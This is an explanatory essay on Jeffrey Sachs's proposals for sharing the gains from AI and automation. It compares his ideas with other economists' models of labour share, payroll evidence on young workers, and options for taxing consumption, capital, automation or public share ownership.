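Sachs told the MIT IDE seminar that there was too much "fixation" with jobs in discussions of AI. He thinks shorter working time is one of the main benefits of machines. He roughly estimated in his London slides that the average American adult worked 7.8 hours a day in 1900, counting weekends and holidays, and 3.2 hours in 2015. The French worked 311 fewer hours than Americans in 2016, or nearly eight 40-hour weeks. He admires Norway and Sweden for combining advanced technology with generous social benefits and six weeks or more of paid holiday, and he wants Americans to have a right to paid parental leave, holidays and sick leave.

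If automation cut the demand for labour by a tenth, one worker in ten could lose a job, or everyone could take about five more weeks off a year. Sachs calls the second outcome "shared leisure". At an unchanged hourly wage, everyone would then earn a tenth less, so shorter hours would make people better off only if they valued the time more than the lost pay, or if the machines' owners made up the difference. If employers had to fund the time off as paid leave, each hour of human work would cost them more and machines would become more attractive. Funding it from general taxation would avoid that problem but add to public spending.

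### Countries without the export route

When the owners of machines and the workers those machines displace live in the same country, its government can tax the owners and pay the workers. Poor countries may not have that option, because the robots that compete with their garment workers can belong to people who live and pay tax abroad.

Sachs (2019), in *Some Brief Reflections on Digital Technologies and Economic Development*, describes how East Asian countries developed from the 1960s by exporting clothing and assembled electronics, a path that automation is closing. The work employed large numbers of people with few skills, and the foreign earnings paid for imported machinery. Families could afford more schooling, and governments taxed the growing export industries to build infrastructure. Each country then moved into more skilled work, and poorer neighbours took over the sewing and assembly.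 If robots can do that work, poor countries must accept lower prices for their exports or lose the market.

Sachs's answer for poor countries is mostly about finding capital. He wants them to develop other exports, including renewable energy, tourism, information services and highly mechanised farming and mining, with foreign companies bringing money and technology. Private investors would pay for much of the digital network. Cities would borrow abroad to build roads, water systems and power lines. New infrastructure makes nearby land more valuable, so a property tax could capture part of the increase and repay the loans. Foreign aid would help pay for secondary schools, vocational training and universities. Owners of software for health, education and government would supply it free or at marginal cost.

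The borrowing plan carries a risk that he doesn't discuss. Land values rise when people with incomes want to live in a place. He cites a UN projection that towns and cities will have 2.3 billion more people in 2050 than in 2020, but if those people don't find work, the property tax may not cover the debt, especially if the loans are in dollars and the tax is in local currency.

Garment exports also earned foreign currency while paying wages to millions. Mechanised mines and farms can earn foreign currency without paying much in wages. A government would have to tax them and spend the money on people, perhaps by hiring the nurses, teachers and builders that poorer countries are likely to need, according to the FII Institute's 2026 follow-up.

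Sachs saw online work as a source of jobs as well as export earnings. In 2019 he suggested coding teams that work for clients in distant time zones, and in 2025 he still thought online work could create tens of millions of decent jobs in developing countries. Low wages are less of an advantage when workers compete with software, and the *Remote Labor Index* challenges this part of his plan most directly because it tests the same kind of service, projects that a client can send anywhere.

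Sachs has become less hopeful about the poorest countries. In 2019 he expected digital technology to bring them far more benefits than drawbacks, chiefly through better health care, education and government. In 2025, in *The Macroeconomics of AI and the Digital Economy*, he warned that they could remain trapped in poverty unless they soon gained infrastructure, education and "a modicum of financial wealth". He did not say how they would acquire that wealth.

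### No rates, and no majority yet

Sachs gives no rates for the taxes he proposes in these essays, talks and interviews, and no budgets for the spending. His models include a levy of 22 per cent and a tax of about 70 per cent, but these apply to hypothetical economies. He comes closest to a costing when he discusses schools in poor countries. The 2019 essay refers to studies by the International Monetary Fund and the UN's Sustainable Development Solutions Network, which found that the poorest countries cannot pay for universal secondary education themselves, but it doesn't give the size of the funding gap.

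Sachs presents much of the programme as unfinished. The policy section of the 2025 paper is mostly questions, including how governments should tax older owners of wealth to support young workers, although he had offered a worked example of this in 2012. In the December 2025 interview, transcribed by Buyside Digest, Taggart asked whether redistribution was the whole answer or whether most people could still have a role in the economy. Sachs replied, "I don't know the answers to this", and doubted that anyone else did. He was "pretty sure" only that predistribution was part of the answer.

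He was much more definite that politics was the obstacle. He told Taggart that technology could make everyone better off, but that American politics was "completely dysfunctional" and neither party was working on the problem. His example was Obamacare, the 2010 expansion of health insurance, which by his figure cost half of 1 per cent of national income and still caused a decade of political conflict. The fund in his 2012 example pays out about 6 per cent of output, roughly twelve times as much.

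Sachs finds some hope for reform in the fact that the gains go to so few people. He said the ten richest Americans together owned $2.3 trillion, so nearly every voter stood to gain from reform and a politician would eventually notice. He also pointed to the New Deal of the 1930s, when the United States created Social Security, though he said industrial workers in the nineteenth century waited about fifty years for a general rise in living standards. Eleven months after the interview, Californians rejected the billionaire tax amid warnings of capital flight, which Sachs had seen driving down corporate taxes in 2011.

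## Where do other economists agree and disagree with him?

Recent economic models of AI mostly predict, as Sachs does, that owners of capital will take a growing part of national income. Economists disagree about whether workers will be poorer as a result, what governments should tax, whether they should hold automation back, and whether the public should receive payments or own shares.

### Can a smaller share be enough?

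Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the labour share is a poor guide to how workers will fare. Their total income is GDP multiplied by the labour share, so growth can make up for a smaller share. In his blog post *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he starts from an economy that would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and pay 60 per cent of its income to workers. If AI raises growth to 5 per cent, the economy after ten years is 34 per cent larger than it would have been, and workers as a group lose nothing unless their share drops below about 45 per cent. With 10 per cent growth, that threshold falls to 28 per cent.

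In Tabarrok's most dramatic case, the labour share falls to 22.9 per cent while the economy grows by 10 per cent a year. A transfer of 5.3 per cent of GDP would keep total labour income where it would have been without AI. In a pessimistic case based on Acemoglu's work, the share falls only to 56.6 per cent, but growth is 2.1 per cent, and workers would still need a transfer of 2.7 per cent of GDP.

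In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a fuller model to compare three scenarios for 2030, without assigning them probabilities. They define "cognitive" workers as managers, professionals, and sales and office staff.

| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
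|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, total labour income hardly changes, but cognitive workers as a group earn 31 per cent less because they have lower wages and fewer jobs. Other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. Making up the cognitive workers' loss would take about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues say transfers on this scale have no precedent as a response to new technology.

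Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, finds this too pessimistic. He points out that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, during a recession. He also expects much of the adjustment to happen as older accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead.

The young can also lose even if total pay stays the same. The Anthropic model has no age groups, but Sachs and Kotlikoff's 2012 example does. When machines improve in that example, total pay for skilled and unskilled work nearly doubles at first, from 12.3 to 23.3 by the example's equations, but the wage of the young halves because all the skilled workers are old. In the extreme scenario, the young would lose similarly if older people held most of the jobs whose pay rose. They would gain if, as Tabarrok expects, they could move into those jobs more easily than older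 people.

Sachs's stronger prediction, that real wages will probably fall at every skill level, depends on whether displaced workers can find other work. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement one another, so cheaper office work raises demand for electricians and builders. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their analysis stops at 2030. Sachs could reply that robots will take over those jobs after software takes over office work, as he has assumed in his models since 2012.

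More capital raises the average wage here, whereas in the 2012 example extra machines could only lower the unskilled wage. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends 9.7 per cent above its no-AI level. It ends 9.2 per cent below that level if investment responds weakly to higher returns, and 30.1 per cent above it if savers supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return.

### Young workers since 2022

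The best evidence on age comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people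 use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

Young people shifted towards less exposed work, as Tabarrok would expect. But their total employment fell by about 2 per cent, while that of people aged 35 to 40 rose by 11 per cent. Base pay has adjusted much less than employment, so the study offers little support so far for Sachs's prediction of falling wages. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. The employment gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But they also note in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms.

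In France, permanent hiring of young people has also fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a shortfall of 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

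However, fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer posts to fill, so hiring can fall without a loss of jobs, although this still hurts people who don't yet have a job.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was reducing it.

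### Tax what people spend, or what they own?

Sachs wants to tax capital income. Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to tax consumption and rents instead, and to leave the normal return to capital untaxed as long as people account for most consumption.

Korinek and Lockwood start with how taxes affect saving. Suppose someone has $100, which would grow to $150 if saved. A consumption tax of 25 per cent lets them buy $80 of goods now or $120 later, so they still gain 50 per cent by waiting. A 20 per cent tax on the return lets them buy $100 of goods now or $140 later, so they gain only 40 per cent. The tax on the return therefore discourages saving, and less saving means fewer machines. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can always replace such a tax with a consumption tax in a way that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

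The consumption tax in this example has the same effect as taking 20 per cent of the $100 at the start. Korinek and Lockwood reject an explicit levy on existing wealth as impractical, but they acknowledge that an unexpected consumption tax is an implicit one. Older owners would pay it as they spent their windfall, and the government could give the revenue to the young, much as in the 2012 scheme.

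People in Korinek and Lockwood's model live forever, so their proof doesn't cover someone who has already retired and would pay the new tax without living to see much of the benefit. Sachs wants retired people who own the machines to bear that loss. The government would have to return the money to pensioners with no windfall through a payment.

Tabarrok's tax proposal would also help the young. He suggests replacing some or all federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6 per cent of GDP, with a broad consumption tax. If workers receive 45 per cent of income and do about 45 per cent of the spending, they would pay about 45 cents in consumption tax for every dollar they save in payroll tax. Retired people, who pay no payroll tax, would pay more. Sachs also recommended a payroll tax cut in 2016, but he wanted rich shareholders to pay for it.

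Korinek and Lockwood agree with the part of Sachs's tech tax that falls on monopoly profit, and their analysis offers a possible defence of his wider tax on capital income. Consumption taxes have practical limits, such as evasion. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its current taxes. They find that some tax on the normal return on capital is justified if a government can't raise its consumption tax any further. The best rate is higher if tax officials also can't tell rent from the normal return, which is often the case with patents.

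Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes for a later stage, when autonomous AI systems own most capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. Something similar could happen if a few human owners already consume all they want and reinvest the rest. Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI-owned capital to a growing tree from which the government takes a harvest for people, so taking more now leaves a smaller tree for later.

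In their simplest case, the government should take about 4 per cent a year, a common estimate of how much people discount the future. If the capital grows by 20 per cent a year before tax and people are less willing to wait for future consumption, the best rate is about 11 per cent, because later generations will be much richer. At that stage their recommendation resembles the wealth tax that Sachs wants for the super-rich.

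### Slow it, steer it or share it

At MIT in 2017, Sachs advised people to welcome automation and share the income from it. Acemoglu doubts that sharing is enough, arguing in *It's Good Jobs, Stupid* (2019) that no society has achieved shared prosperity through redistribution alone, and that good jobs also give people purpose. He wants governments to encourage technologies that create new tasks for workers, and to stop favouring those that merely replace them.

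Daron Acemoglu's argument is strongest for what he and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which displace workers but barely raise productivity. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which the AI from their "substantial" scenario mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks and arrives when capital is scarce, while displaced workers struggle to change occupation. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 per cent of the gain.

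Sachs has replied to Acemoglu that he expects far larger gains, which would leave more to share. But Sachs's own 2015 robot model partly supports Acemoglu, because small improvements in robots can harm later generations in the model, even though very large ones help them. Both economists want machines that complement workers.

Tax systems may already encourage firms to replace workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* points out that employers reduce their payroll tax when they replace staff with AI. An American employer pays 7.65 per cent on most wages, so a worker on $50,000 costs $53,825 before other benefits. Replacing that worker with a $52,000 AI system would save the firm money, even though the system costs more than the worker's pay.

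The paper suggests taxing companies' use of AI, and also taxing data centres so that firms don't avoid the first tax by building their own systems. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use at this stage, because taxing it makes production less efficient. Sachs's payroll tax cut would reduce the bias without taxing AI, if it included the employer's part.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) give another reason to slow automation, one that applies even if the government cares only about profits. Workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but its competitors bear most of the loss in spending.

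Suppose an industry has seven firms, and a worker costs $100 while AI does the same task for $30. A displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost pay from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's goods. Each replacement therefore saves the firm $70 and reduces the industry's sales by $35, but the firm itself loses only $5 of those sales. If the cost of installing AI rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks. All seven would make more profit if they stopped at 35 per cent. A tax of $30 on each automated task would make them stop there.

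Several of Sachs's proposals would not change firms' decisions about automation. A tax on profits reduces the gain from automation and its cost by the same proportion. An equal payment to everyone raises sales whether or not a firm automates. By the model's formula, firms would still automate about 61 per cent of tasks even if they gave all their profits to workers. Payments to displaced workers reduce the excess automation because they replace the workers' lost spending, and they eliminate it if they replace all of that spending.

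The result depends on lost wages reducing demand. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's goods, and the excess is smaller if they spend some of their profits there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also measure the loss in money, so they miss part of what people gain from lower prices when AI raises output. Sachs could reply that owners in his models spend or invest everything they earn, so total demand doesn't fall, and a tax on automation would leave less output to share.

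### A dividend for everyone

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, wants the public to own part of companies' capital. In *The Universal Right to Capital Income* (2016), he proposed that companies selling shares on the stock market for the first time should give a percentage of them to a public trust, which would pay the dividends equally to everyone. He argues that the public helped create this capital through state-funded research and the data people supply when they use a search engine. He also thinks workers would resent paying taxes for a basic income that went to people who chose not to work.

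The trust resembles Sachs and Kotlikoff's public fund, except that their fund pays only the young and takes capital that already exists. Varoufakis's rule would not apply to companies that listed their shares long ago, as most of the largest technology companies did. It could also discourage new companies. If investors need $8 a year on every $100 and the trust takes a tenth of the shares for free, a project has to earn about $8.90 a year per $100 to give investors the return they need.

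A government could avoid this by buying the shares. Korinek and Lockwood favour public funds of this kind because they work as insurance, paying little if AI disappoints and much more if it transforms the economy. They advise governments to start buying before AI transforms the economy, because once share prices reflect the expected profits from AI, a government that buys at the market price can expect only an ordinary return.

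If the five companies that Sachs discussed in 2018 made the profits assumed earlier for the tech tax, a 10 per cent stake in them would earn about $50 a year for each American. Paying for the 9 per cent of GDP in Anthropic's extreme scenario would take about a sixth of all capital income, measured before deducting the cost of replacing worn-out machines. An equal dividend would still be a poor way to compensate the losers in that scenario, because an electrician whose wage had risen by a third would receive as much as an unemployed accountant.

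Sachs has proposed both transfers and ownership, which he would provide through a capital grant to newborns. Like the 2012 fund, Varoufakis's trust has an advantage over that grant because nobody can sell their share of it.
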